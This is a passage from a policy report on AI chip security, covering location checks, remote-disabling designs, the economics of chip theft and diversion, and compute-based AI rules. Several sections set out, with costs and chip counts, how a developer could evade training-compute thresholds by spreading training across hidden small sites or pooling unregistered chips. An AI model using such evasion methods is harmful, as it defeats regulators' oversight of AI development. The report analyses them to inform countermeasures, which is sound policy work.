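On 18 November 2026, Rehman wrote that Congress was negotiating the Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, with the final text due in December. The Act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering for inclusion. If the Act became law that month, the requirement might not take effect until December 2027.

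#### Whether it is feasible

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

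Foster's recollection alone would be weak evidence because he wants the bill to pass, but it fits what Nvidia has done. The company had built a location feature by December 2025 and less than a year later made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers. Researchers have also tested a basic version of delay-based verification on H100s.

The association's objection is stronger if "feasible" means hard to beat. No one has shown that the method can withstand a determined smuggler who owns the machines and has time to attack the keys. But AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a check can be useful without being fully secure, and Feldgoise similarly says that location checks would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. BIS has so few people to look for diverted chips that a steady supply of leads would be valuable even if the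 most capable smugglers escaped.

#### Periodic audits and long deadlines

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects to the bill's description of inspections as "periodic" on-site audits. The word allows surprise visits but does not require them, and an owner who knows the date can prepare. An owner who has diverted chips needs to bring in substitutes, such as borrowed servers or replicas, whereas the owner in a weapons inspection might move forbidden equipment out. Random visits at short notice would make both harder, and the Commerce Department could require them in its regulations without a change to the bill.

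Rehman also considers the deadlines too long, given how quickly AI is advancing. The department could act sooner, but a year does seem long for checks that rely on existing technology, when the largest shipments alleged in the Super Micro case took only a few weeks.

### What location checks miss

Every method has trouble with chips that are travelling, switched off or under an intruder's control.

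| Method | Chips in transit | Chips switched off | Hijacked chips that have not moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document checks | Show only the declared route | Show delivery, not presence | Show nothing wrong |
| On-site inspection | Finds them only if inspectors stop the shipment | Can count them, but must switch them on to authenticate them | Finds every chip in place |
| Video inspection | Does not cover the journey | Can show them, but not prove they are real | Shows every chip in place |
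| Random return request | Owner cannot return a chip still on its way | Works if the owner can send the chip | Owner can return the chip |
| Delay-based check | Gets no reply | Gets no reply | Confirms the correct location |

A chip that doesn't reply may be in a smuggler's warehouse, or its owner may be waiting for power at a new data centre. An authority could set a deadline for each chip's first reply after delivery. If it allowed 90 days, smugglers could get a shipment to China long before the deadline passed, but investigators would at least know which buyer to visit. A shorter deadline would give earlier warnings but more false alarms about honest owners whose data centres were behind schedule. Older chips that cannot attest would never reply, so inspectors would have to check them in person.

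A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The article's other claim, that tracking cannot work at scale, looks weaker now that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

To find misuse of chips that have not moved, an auditor has to look at the work the chips do. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits in which cloud companies calculate how much computation each customer has used, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time. The company compares the total with its billing records. The audits are designed to enforce possible limits on foreign cloud customers, but the same comparison could reveal some hijacks. For example,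 100 GPUs running continuously for 30 days provide 72,000 GPU-hours. If the company can account for only 60,000, someone may have used the other 12,000 without paying. Like the owner's records, the audit would miss an intruder who used a customer's stolen password.

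## Remote disabling and the risks it adds

A location check can show that a server has gone missing, but the server still works for whoever has it. Remote disabling would stop a chip from working, or prevent it from starting, unless an outside party authorised it. That party, and anyone who broke into its systems, could also disable chips that nobody has stolen.

### Four designs

#### A stop command

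An authority disables a chip remotely by sending it a signed command to stop. The chip checks the signature against a stored public key, so whoever holds the matching private key, probably the manufacturer or a government, can disable it.

An offline chip never receives a shutdown message, so it carries on working. The owner of a connected chip can block the message, because the owner controls what data reach the chip. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) therefore consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off-switch. Signed messages are a mature technology, but Nvidia says it has built no remote off-switch into its chips.

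#### An expiring licence

Under this design, a chip works only while someone keeps authorising it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would control an essential function, such as addition or the routing of data, and would work as follows:

1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
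2. The authoriser uses its private key to sign a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits, then adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block stops doing its part and the chip's calculations fail.

The random number prevents the owner from using the same licence twice. The private key stays with the authoriser, so unlike in the attacks on trusted hardware described earlier, an attacker who opens the chip finds no secret to extract. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add only about 0.5% to an H100's 80 billion transistors.

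An offline chip runs until its allowance is used up. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore a broken connection or bring in new licences on a storage device. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. A thief who unplugs a server would therefore need a new licence to use it, but an honest operator would also need one after a power cut.

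The authoriser would have to run a large and very reliable service. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips have 1,000 blocks each, and every block needs two licences a day. That comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

Other versions are simpler or less drastic. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), the licence is a budget of computing operations that an outside authority must renew. Ansari describes a RAND scheme in which a GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires.

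Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, estimated that a firmware update could bring basic licensing to existing chips within a year. The chips would need to verify new firmware, prevent old versions from being reinstalled and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. This is the quickest route, but a skilled attacker with physical access might need to defeat only one mechanism. In April 2026, Ansari judged hardware off-switches plausible but still without working prototypes.

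#### An activation lock

The manufacturer ships the chip locked and releases a code once the buyer confirms delivery. The chip checks that the code is genuine and matches its serial number. The manufacturer or seller holds the signing key. An offline chip stays locked until someone enters the code, but after that it needs no further outside communication.

Intel already sells a related product, Intel On Demand, which unlocks extra features on its server processors. A delivery lock for data-centre GPUs does not appear to be on the market.

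#### A processor that enforces rules

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put the AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, inside a tamper-proof enclosure. The guarantee processor would monitor all data entering or leaving the AI chip and could check the work against agreed rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, another system would erase the secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep that system separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

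New rules would arrive as signed firmware updates. Either the owner, a single government or a group of states could hold the signing keys. The guarantee processor could block the AI chip unless the owner installed an update at regular intervals, for example every three months. An offline chip would then stop at the end of the interval or fall back to a basic set of permitted uses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that rules involving time need a reliable clock. Without one, an owner might be able to extend the interval indefinitely.

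In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of FlexHEG in under two years, then retrofit it to existing chips. Those two years have passed, and Ansari's 2026 review still listed FlexHEG among designs that lack working prototypes. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

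### Whether locks would reduce theft

The argument for locks is that thieves steal chips to resell them and a chip that doesn't work has little resale value, so locks should make theft less profitable and less common. The argument also assumes that thieves know about the locks before they steal and that buyers cannot remove them cheaply.

#### The evidence from phones

In September 2013 Apple introduced Activation Lock, which prevents anyone from erasing and reusing an iPhone without the owner's password. In June 2014 the New York Attorney General's office reported, using police figures, that iPhone robberies in the six months after the lock appeared were 38% lower in San Francisco and 24% lower in London than in the previous six months. Robberies of Samsung phones, which mostly had no such lock at the time, rose by 12% in San Francisco and 3% in London. In New York City, robberies involving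 Apple products fell by 19% between the first five months of 2013 and the same months of 2014, while all robberies fell by 10%.

These are before-and-after counts rather than an experiment. The San Francisco and London figures also compare different seasons, although the Samsung figures suggest that the season does not explain the fall. In New York, robberies of Apple products fell to about 10% below the level implied by the general trend. Some thieves may have switched to phones without locks, in which case total theft fell by less than the Apple figures suggest.

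Locks did not end phone theft. Thieves stole about 80,000 phones in London in 2024, and journalists have traced some stolen phones to markets in Shenzhen, where dealers sell locked ones for parts.

#### How far GPUs are similar

An eight-GPU server also contains ordinary processors, memory modules, storage drives and network cards, which would still work if the GPUs were locked. In the earlier model of a thief's gain, with an $11.4 million load and a penalty worth $5 million, theft breaks even if the load sells for 14% of its lawful value. These parts would have to fetch about $77,000 per server to reach that point.

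Used parts might not sell for that much, but the memory shortage makes it more likely that they would. Thieves can also steal memory on its own, and the load that disappeared between Salt Lake City and El Paso included more than 100,000 modules. The high-bandwidth memory next to the GPU would be much harder to resell separately because it is part of the same package.

Thieves may not know which chips have locks. Those who took trailers of sand in Fremont, expecting chips, are unlikely to have known whether the chips would be locked. Even well-informed thieves might take the risk while many chips remain unlocked. In the same model, if a locked load sells for 5% of its lawful value and an unlocked one for 50%, theft stops being profitable only when about 79% of loads have locks. If export demand raises the price of an unlocked load to 120% of its lawful value, that threshold rises to 92%.

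A state buyer or a state-backed company might try to remove the lock. Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret $1 billion project from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. A more ambitious aim is to withstand a government that possesses the chips. An attacker physically editing the circuits would have to disable most of the security blocks without damaging the working parts beside them. In early December 2026, an eight-GPU B300 server cost about $2.45 million more in China than in the United States, or about $306,000 more per chip. If the attacker had to alter 5,000 of the 10,000 blocks on every chip, that premium would cover only about $61 per block, which seems far too little to pay for such precise work.

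An attacker who found a logical flaw in the security blocks or stole a signing key could unlock every chip that shared the weakness, which would take much less effort than breaking into each chip separately. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes firmware that disables chips after tampering or unauthorised movement. Because attackers could bypass these protections, it aims to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work rather than to achieve perfect security.

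On this evidence, locks would probably reduce thefts of whole servers for resale. They would do less against thieves who want memory and other parts, and little against a government that finds a general way to unlock the chips.

### The case against a disabling key

A mistake or an attack that stopped 3.4 million B300s for one day would cost about $590 million in computing time, at the late-November rent of $7.19 per GPU-hour. Nvidia's neocloud partners alone may have enough power for at least that many by the end of 2026.

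The danger of remote disabling depends on its design. With a stop command, someone who stole the private key could disable every connected chip that accepted the command. If chips relied on expiring licences instead, the thief could issue valid licences to keep them running. The greater danger to honest owners would then be loss of the key or an interruption to the licensing service. Petrie warns that destroying every copy of the key would disable the chips permanently, and recommends encrypted backups in several places. Criminals could also attack the service and demand a ransom before the current licences ran out. Even without an attacker, a flaw in the security blocks could stop lawful work.

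#### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. It argued that hackers could exploit these features, and compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. It also cited the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from the 1990s that would have let the government decipher private communications. Nvidia rejected a comparison with phone locks because those are optional and the user controls them.

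Nvidia is right that GPUs differ from phones. A lock controlled by the owner could deter cargo theft, but it would not stop smuggling, because the smuggler may be the owner. The comparison with the Clipper chip is weaker, because Clipper would have given officials access to the content of messages, whereas a licence check only needs the chip to send out random numbers. Petrie puts this at about 10 kilobytes, although operators of isolated data centres might still worry about secrets leaking through the same channel.

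Nvidia also has a commercial interest in reassuring foreign customers. Days before its statement, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, announced an inquiry into whether the H20 had features that could track it or shut it down. Nvidia had made the H20, a less powerful chip, for the Chinese market, and the Trump administration had recently said it would approve exports of the chip. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that Chinese authorities were urging companies to avoid it.

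China also wanted to support its own chipmakers, so the episode does not show how many sales chipmakers would lose by adding a real kill switch. But Nvidia denied that the H20 had one, and no American law required one, which suggests that the mere prospect of remote disabling can give a government grounds to discourage purchases. Other foreign buyers might also turn to suppliers whose chips Washington could not switch off. However, Petrie suggested in 2024 that locks might increase sales elsewhere by allowing chipmakers to sell to some customers whom export rules exclude.

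#### What has changed since

Nvidia has since moved towards tracking chips, but apparently not towards disabling them. TechRound reported that the company said its fleet-monitoring software had "no kill switch" and that its servers could not send new data back to a GPU. According to Stanciuc, in November 2026 Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds and created the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both Jensen Huang and the board. These changes may help Nvidia find diverted chips.

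Some technology policy experts fear that compulsory tracking will lead to more intrusive controls. This would be a small technical step, because if a chip had to receive a reply from a trusted landmark to keep working, the landmark's operator could disable it by not replying. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the requests anonymous so that the operator could not single out one chip, but they acknowledge that the operator might refuse to answer anonymous requests.

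### How designers would limit the power

#### Several key holders

The designers mainly guard against abuse by dividing control among several parties. Suppose n parties each hold a key, and a licence needs signatures from k of them. A thief would have to steal k keys to forge a licence, and renewals would stop if n − k + 1 parties refused to sign or lost their keys.

If five governments hold keys and a licence needs three signatures, an attacker must steal three keys to forge a licence, and three governments must refuse to sign to block one. Requiring all five signatures makes forgery harder but lets any one government stop every chip. Requiring only one signature means that a single stolen key is enough to forge a licence, but all five governments must refuse to block one. The number of keys needed for forgery and the number of refusals needed for a shutdown always add up to one more than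 the number of governments, so a group of fixed size can protect itself better against forgery only by making a shutdown easier. Giving each batch of chips its own keys would limit the damage from either.

Ansari thinks many states would reject giving one authority the leverage that comes with the power to disable chips, and found no detailed design for sharing that power. Sharing it would not remove the objection, because a government outside the group that shared it would have little reason to trust the group more than it trusted the US government.

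#### Limited scope

Petrie and colleagues propose a baseline of uses that no authority could revoke, which they compare to a bill of rights. A chip without a current licence could still run approved models or work in a cluster too small to be dangerous. This would reduce the effect of an outage or a political dispute. But it would be hard to make owners install fixes, so any loophole in the baseline could last as long as the chip.

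A generous baseline would also weaken the lock's effect on theft. If a stolen eight-GPU server could still run popular models, many buyers would pay well for it. Limiting unlicensed chips to 1% of their performance would deter thieves more, but would do far more harm to an honest owner whose licence had lapsed.

#### Open design

If manufacturers published the design, outside experts could look for hidden functions and compare the plans with scans of randomly chosen chips. Different companies could make the guarantee processor and its enclosure, so that neither controlled the whole system. These measures partly answer Nvidia's objection to secret backdoors. They would not prevent misuse of a publicly known function, and scans could miss a change made to only a few chips.

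#### Expiry instead of command

Because licences expire, an owner cannot keep a chip running just by blocking messages, and an attacker with a stolen licence key cannot shut down every chip at once. The authority can still stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence. A two-day licence stops a diverted chip quickly but leaves little time to repair a broken licensing service. A 30-day licence is safer for honest owners but gives a smuggler up to a month of use.

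FlexHEG's designers also offer a version that verifies what chips are doing but enforces nothing. Because this version cannot disable chips, it removes the risk of a shutdown, but governments would have to respond to violations in other ways.

### Whom each design would stop

The designs differ most in how they would affect a smuggler whose buyer is willing to help.

| Design | Cargo thief | Smuggler with a cooperative buyer | Hijacker |
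|---|---|---|---|
| Stop command | Works only if the chip goes online and accepts the message | Buyer blocks the message | Stops the owner's work as well |
| Expiring licence | Chip needs a new licence after losing power | Works if the authority learns of the diversion and refuses renewal | No effect on a licensed chip |
| Activation lock | Chip stays locked if stolen before delivery | Front company activates the chip, then exports it | No effect on an activated chip |
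| FlexHEG | Can require a licence and destroy a chip after tampering | Can also require proof of location | Can block forbidden jobs but not ordinary ones |

An activation lock is best suited to cargo theft. It protects chips in transit, when physical custody is weakest, and nobody can use it to shut down chips that are already running. It would not protect a server stolen from a data hall after activation, and an insider at the seller could still release codes to thieves. But it is a sensible place to start because it would need no permanent licensing service.

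To stop a smuggler, the authoriser needs continuing control over the chips and good information about them. A front company in Malaysia could collect random numbers from servers in Shenzhen, send them to the authoriser and pass the licences back. The authoriser would see what looked like a lawful customer making routine requests unless it also checked where the chips were.

Belfield has suggested that the authority could withhold further licences from diverted chips once investigators discover the diversion. The US blacklisting of Megaspeed in November 2026 restricted its future purchases but did not switch off the chips it already had. If the US had been able to switch them off, the decision would have been far more serious, because it could have cut off Megaspeed's lawful customers before any court had tested the allegations.

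Locks offer little protection against hijacking, because the intruder uses chips that the owner has already activated and licensed. FlexHEG could require outside approval for any large training run, including one started by an intruder, but an intruder running a finished model might look like any other user. An owner who discovers the intrusion can cancel the job, change the passwords or cut the power without help from an outside authority.

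## How much missing compute a rule can tolerate

Locks, location checks and inspections will all miss some chips. Working chips are unaccounted compute if the authority meant to track them doesn't know who holds them or where they are. How much they matter depends on how a rule uses compute and on how many chips one developer can gather in secret.

### Rules that depend on compute

A training threshold places duties on a developer once a model's training uses more than a set number of operations (single additions or multiplications). A registry records who holds which chips. A cap forbids training above a limit.

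| Rule | Line | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | Applies, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York and Illinois laws | 10^26 operations | Take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Proposed international agreement | Ban above 10^24 operations | Proposal only |

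EU law presumes that a general-purpose model above its compute threshold has "high impact capabilities", and the model's developer must assess and reduce systemic risks. The 2026 amendments did not change the threshold, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The duties took effect in August 2025 and became enforceable a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The European Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

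The California, New York and Illinois laws all reserve their heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small, secretive developer would escape most of them (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*). These laws may change. In November, California's governor proposed emergency shutdown powers and compulsory outside oversight (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*), while a draft bill in the House would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

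*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains the strictest proposal. Besides the ban in the table, it would require owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and accept continuous on-site checks of how they use the chips. If inspectors could not rule out forbidden work, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

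Ansari found that the EU and US compute thresholds relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. These rules bind the developer, whoever owns the hardware, so missing chips are not a breach, but they make a false figure harder to catch. Under a ban, someone could use the missing chips for the forbidden training run.

### When missing chips add up to a training run

The number of chips a run needs is

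N = C / (r × t)

where C is the total number of operations, r is the number each chip sustains per second and t is the running time in seconds. An H100 might sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, about 40% of its peak speed. Over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, 1,000 of them would perform about 3 × 10^24.

The calculation uses the GB200, a Blackwell chip sold in racks of 72, as its example of a current chip. Rahman lists a rack speed equivalent to 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second per chip. At 40% of that speed, one GB200 does the work of about 2.3 H100s, somewhat less than the round figure of three used for the smuggling cases.

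| Training compute | H100s needed for 90 days | GB200s needed for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 320 | 140 |
| 10^25 | 3,200 | 1,400 |
| 10^26 | 32,000 | 14,000 |

These figures assume 16-bit arithmetic. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which both chips support, could roughly halve them.

The $11.4 million load that disappeared after leaving Oakland could have held 168 B300s. If they ran at the speed of the GB200, which is from the same generation, they would perform 1.2 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That would break the proposed international ban, but it is 12% of the EU threshold of 10^25 and about 1% of California's 10^26. A single developer would need nine such stolen loads to reach the EU threshold and 85 to reach California's.

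Diversion involves far more compute than theft. Epoch's lowest estimate is that 290,000 H100 equivalents have been smuggled into China, which would be enough for nine training runs of 10^26 operations each in 90 days. A regulator worried about today's thresholds should therefore care far more about diversion than about truck robberies.

More time reduces the number of chips needed. Rahman uses a formula for the longest training run worth doing:

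T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending, each expressed as the natural logarithm of its annual multiple. When efficiency and spending grow quickly, a developer does better to start later with better tools. At current rates (1.37, 3 and 3.5 times a year), the limit is about four and a half months. If an international agreement slowed growth to 6%, 50% and 3% a year, the limit would be about 740 days.

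In 740 days, the 168 stolen B300s would perform 9.7 × 10^24 operations, almost enough to reach the EU threshold. So a rule that slows AI development also makes each missing chip more useful to someone breaking the rule.

### Running a model takes far fewer chips

A training-compute threshold does little to restrict someone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, because the training is already finished and running the model adds no training compute.

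If the model has a trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in one byte, it needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. An eight-GPU Blackwell server with 192 gigabytes per GPU has 1,536 gigabytes, so each of the 21 servers in the Oakland example could hold a complete copy.

Each copy can serve many users at once. If the model uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, producing a token takes roughly 80 billion operations. At 10% of peak speed, the 168 GPUs would produce about 470,000 tokens a second, enough for more than 9,000 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens a second. The model's size and the 10% are illustrative, but even a tenth of that output would be enough to run hundreds of copies of an AI agent in parallel.

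Scher and Thiergart think models are difficult to monitor once they are running, because a verifier would have to know about every deployed copy. They suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This can work for a model whose weights are secret, but not for one that anyone can download.

They also propose giving each group of 128 chips fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, enough for text but not for the data that sites exchange during training. This would stop declared chips from joining a large training run while letting their owner serve customers, but it would do nothing about missing chips.

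### Training on scattered chips

Thousands of chips in one building are hard to hide. The 3,200 H100s needed for 10^25 operations would draw about 4 megawatts. To avoid detection, the developer in Rahman's model spreads the work among sites that are each below the proposed registration threshold of 16 H100s.

The method is a family of techniques called DiLoCo. Each site trains its own copy of the model for several steps, and then the sites average their changes over the internet. This needs much less communication than ordinary training but wastes some of the compute. Rahman's model estimates the useful part:

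useful compute = raw compute × η × χ

The factor η covers losses from distributing the work. Training for longer between exchanges of updates reduces effective compute by about 9% for a model with 250 billion parameters that exchanges them every 50 steps. Compressing the updates 150-fold reduces it by only 1%. The largest loss usually comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned different things, which can leave between 15% and 90% of the compute effective. If one copy is too big for a site, several sites can share it, with a further loss of effective compute.

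The factor χ covers a different loss, from training a small model on far more data than is efficient. The developer ends up doing this because small sites have little memory.

Rahman assumed ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, up to 740 days of training and a regulator actively looking for hidden sites. The cheapest configurations were:

| Target | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost | Equivalent in an efficient central run |
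|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | 544 GH200s | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies the cost of evading it with scattered chips by more than 120. A threshold of 10^24 is therefore very vulnerable to this kind of evasion, while evading one of 10^26 this way would take the resources of a state or a very large company.

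The last column also weakens Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could produce models as capable as current leading ones. A $3.8 billion network would produce a model about as good as one trained centrally with 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which is Epoch's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Rahman thinks the adjustment too heavily penalizes models trained on moderately more data than is efficient, but this one would use 51 times the efficient amount.

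The estimates become less certain as the network grows. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good training data and that every site finishes on time. The techniques are improving, though. Covenant-72B compressed its updates about nine times more than Rahman originally assumed, with little loss of quality.

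#### Pooling old chips with new ones

Experiments have shown that a single distributed run can mix chip types without harming the result. Rahman warns that a developer could combine older, unregistered hardware with new, tracked hardware and cross a threshold without the regulator knowing.

A developer might declare a 90-day run on 1,000 GB200s, which comes to 7 × 10^24 operations, 3 × 10^24 short of the EU threshold. About 3,100 hidden A100s could make up the difference, and at Rahman's price of $7,000 each, they would cost around $22 million. Hidden chips only have to fill the gap between the declared total and the threshold, so a regulator should pay particular attention to runs that stop just short of it.

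#### Rahman's countermeasures

Rahman rejects limiting internet speeds because it would burden everyone, and rejects monitoring traffic because encryption and disguised traffic would defeat it. Rahman instead recommends a chip registry with location checks, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and a new test for registration.

The new test would cover any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Fifty A100s fall just under the original speed threshold of 16 H100s, but the new test would cover them because they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory. Rahman estimates that the memory test would raise the cost of an illicit 10^25 run by about half. He expects it to place little burden on other owners because an eight-GPU H100 server has only 640 gigabytes. But an eight-GPU Blackwell server would exceed both the memory and speed thresholds,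 so every business that bought one would have to register it. The proposal would therefore affect many more owners than Rahman suggests.

Whistleblowing suits this problem because hundreds of sites need many installers and technicians, any of whom might report what they know. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report export violations. Rahman wants similar rewards for reporting unauthorised training.

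### How a rule could allow for insecure compute

#### A margin below the threshold

A regulator could start close supervision below the real limit, to allow for chips it cannot see. If a developer might secretly control U chips, supervision would begin at

D = C − U × r × t

If the limit is 10^25 operations, subtracting what 1,000 hidden H100s could do in 90 days leaves D at about 6.9 × 10^24. If a developer could have 3,200 hidden H100s, D falls to about zero and the margin is useless. U should be the number of hidden chips that a single developer could plausibly gather, because counting every smuggled chip in the world would reduce D to zero even with a limit of 10^26.

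This margin is this report's own inference, extending an idea in Scher and Thiergart. They propose that a data centre account for its chips' work until the remaining unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. This accounting is imprecise. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) discusses estimating a site's computation from its electricity use. A few standard meters can measure the electricity use of a whole data centre, but the inspector then has to subtract the power used by cooling and other equipment. A 10% error at a site with 10,000 GB200s would hide the work of 1,000 chips, several times more than the Oakland load could have contained. More precise measurement might require a device between each chip and its power supply.

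A margin puts little burden on the regulator, but it does burden honest developers whose runs lie between D and the real limit. A reporting rule would give them extra paperwork, while a ban might force them to give up training runs that the real limit allows.

#### Reporting theft and hijacking

A duty to report losses would give the regulator a better estimate of U. The duty described here is the author's inference, though it resembles other reporting requirements. In 2023, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald proposed a registry that would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or retire a chip. Illinois will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

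Owners and carriers could report stolen serial numbers within a similar deadline. The victim of the Oakland theft went to the police 15 days after the truck left. After a hijacking, the owner would report the number of GPUs, the hours lost and, if known, what the intruder ran. A rule could exempt small cases, such as 64 B300s hijacked for two weeks, which would perform about 7 × 10^22 operations, less than 1% of the EU threshold.

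Filing a report takes little effort, but owners may fear higher insurance premiums and lost customers, so the regulator should keep reports confidential. It should also investigate them, because an owner who had sold chips to a smuggler could report them as stolen and, without an investigation, would have an official record supporting the false claim.

#### Custody duties for carriers and resellers

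Avellar and Grunewald propose document checks for exported chips, similar to those that certification schemes use to trace sustainable commodities. Exporters, accredited auditors or BIS could do the checks, and software could review most of the documents. There is not yet a system for accrediting such auditors.

These checks would mainly cover direct sales. The author infers a wider duty, under which every carrier, warehouse and reseller would record serial numbers and confirm each handover. This would help investigators find the handover at which chips disappeared, whether they were stolen or diverted. The cost would fall most heavily on small resellers, which have few compliance staff, and some might leave the trade. Forged records would still defeat the duty unless someone checked them against the hardware.

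#### Site security as a condition of large purchases

Some export approvals already carry security conditions. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues more broadly that governments should guard advanced chips as they guard enriched uranium. Applying security conditions to large purchases inside the United States is the author's inference.

The purchase size at which the condition starts determines which buyers it burdens. A threshold of 140 Blackwell GPUs, a tenth of what a 90-day training run at 10^25 FLOP needs, would cover purchases of about $10 million or more. For a $10 million purchase, a security measure costing $200,000 a year would add 2% of the price annually, which might be a noticeable expense for a university but hardly for a large cloud company. Buyers could split their orders to stay under the threshold, so sellers would have to add up purchases by related companies. The new Illinois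 law would not replace this condition, because its security requirement concerns model weights rather than chips.

#### Buying back old chips

Scher and Thiergart list centralising and tracking existing chips among the measures governments would need to start early. Paying owners to hand over old chips for destruction goes further, and is this author's inference rather than theirs. It is the only one of these measures that permanently removes chips that cannot attest.

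Buying the 31,250 A100s in Rahman's largest A100 network would cost about $219 million at $7,000 each. Removing the equivalent of one H100 would mean buying just over three A100s for about $22,000. Taxpayers would pay for this, and researchers who rely on cheap second-hand chips would face higher prices. Smugglers could also outbid the government, which would pay $56,000 for eight A100s, while A100 servers in China have sold for up to $82,000. The programme would probably attract honest owners first, leaving the most worrying chips in use. Requiring owners to register old chips when they resell them would cost much less and leave the hardware available for lawful work.

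Loss reporting seems the best of these measures to start with, because it is cheap and makes it easier to set a margin for missing compute. Custody records would do more to address diversion, which accounts for most of the missing chips, but they need cooperation from other countries.

### Whether compute is a weakening lever

Critics of compute governance argue that better algorithms will make any threshold obsolete. Ansari names algorithmic efficiency and distributed training among the main threats to this form of regulation. Rahman uses an estimate that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, it falls tenfold in 2.1 years and a hundredfold in 4.2. A model that needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days today would, after 4.2 years, need only 320 H100s for the same period, or about 140 GB200s, which the Oakland load could supply.

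Defenders reply that algorithms improve for everyone, so a company with 100,000 chips should stay ahead of a thief with 168. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls compute the dominant factor in AI performance. Regulators can also revise their thresholds. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* says the EU threshold should change with algorithms and hardware, and the Commission can classify a model below it as a systemic risk because of its capabilities.

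There are reasons both to raise and to lower a compute threshold over time. Ansari notes that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months, and cites a recommendation to raise the EU threshold to 10^26 so that it keeps separating the riskiest models from the rest. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they make dangerous abilities available with less compute. A regulator that wants to supervise only the leading developers should raise the threshold, and can then tolerate more missing chips, but one trying to keep a particular ability out of reach has to keep lowering it, and will eventually be unable to tolerate the theft of even one truckload of chips.

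The defenders' reply is therefore strong for the first aim but weak for the second, where controls on compute mainly delay evaders. The delay is about two years for each factor of ten between the compute a capability needs today and the compute an evader can gather. It would be nearly six years per factor of ten if an agreement slowed software progress to 50% a year.
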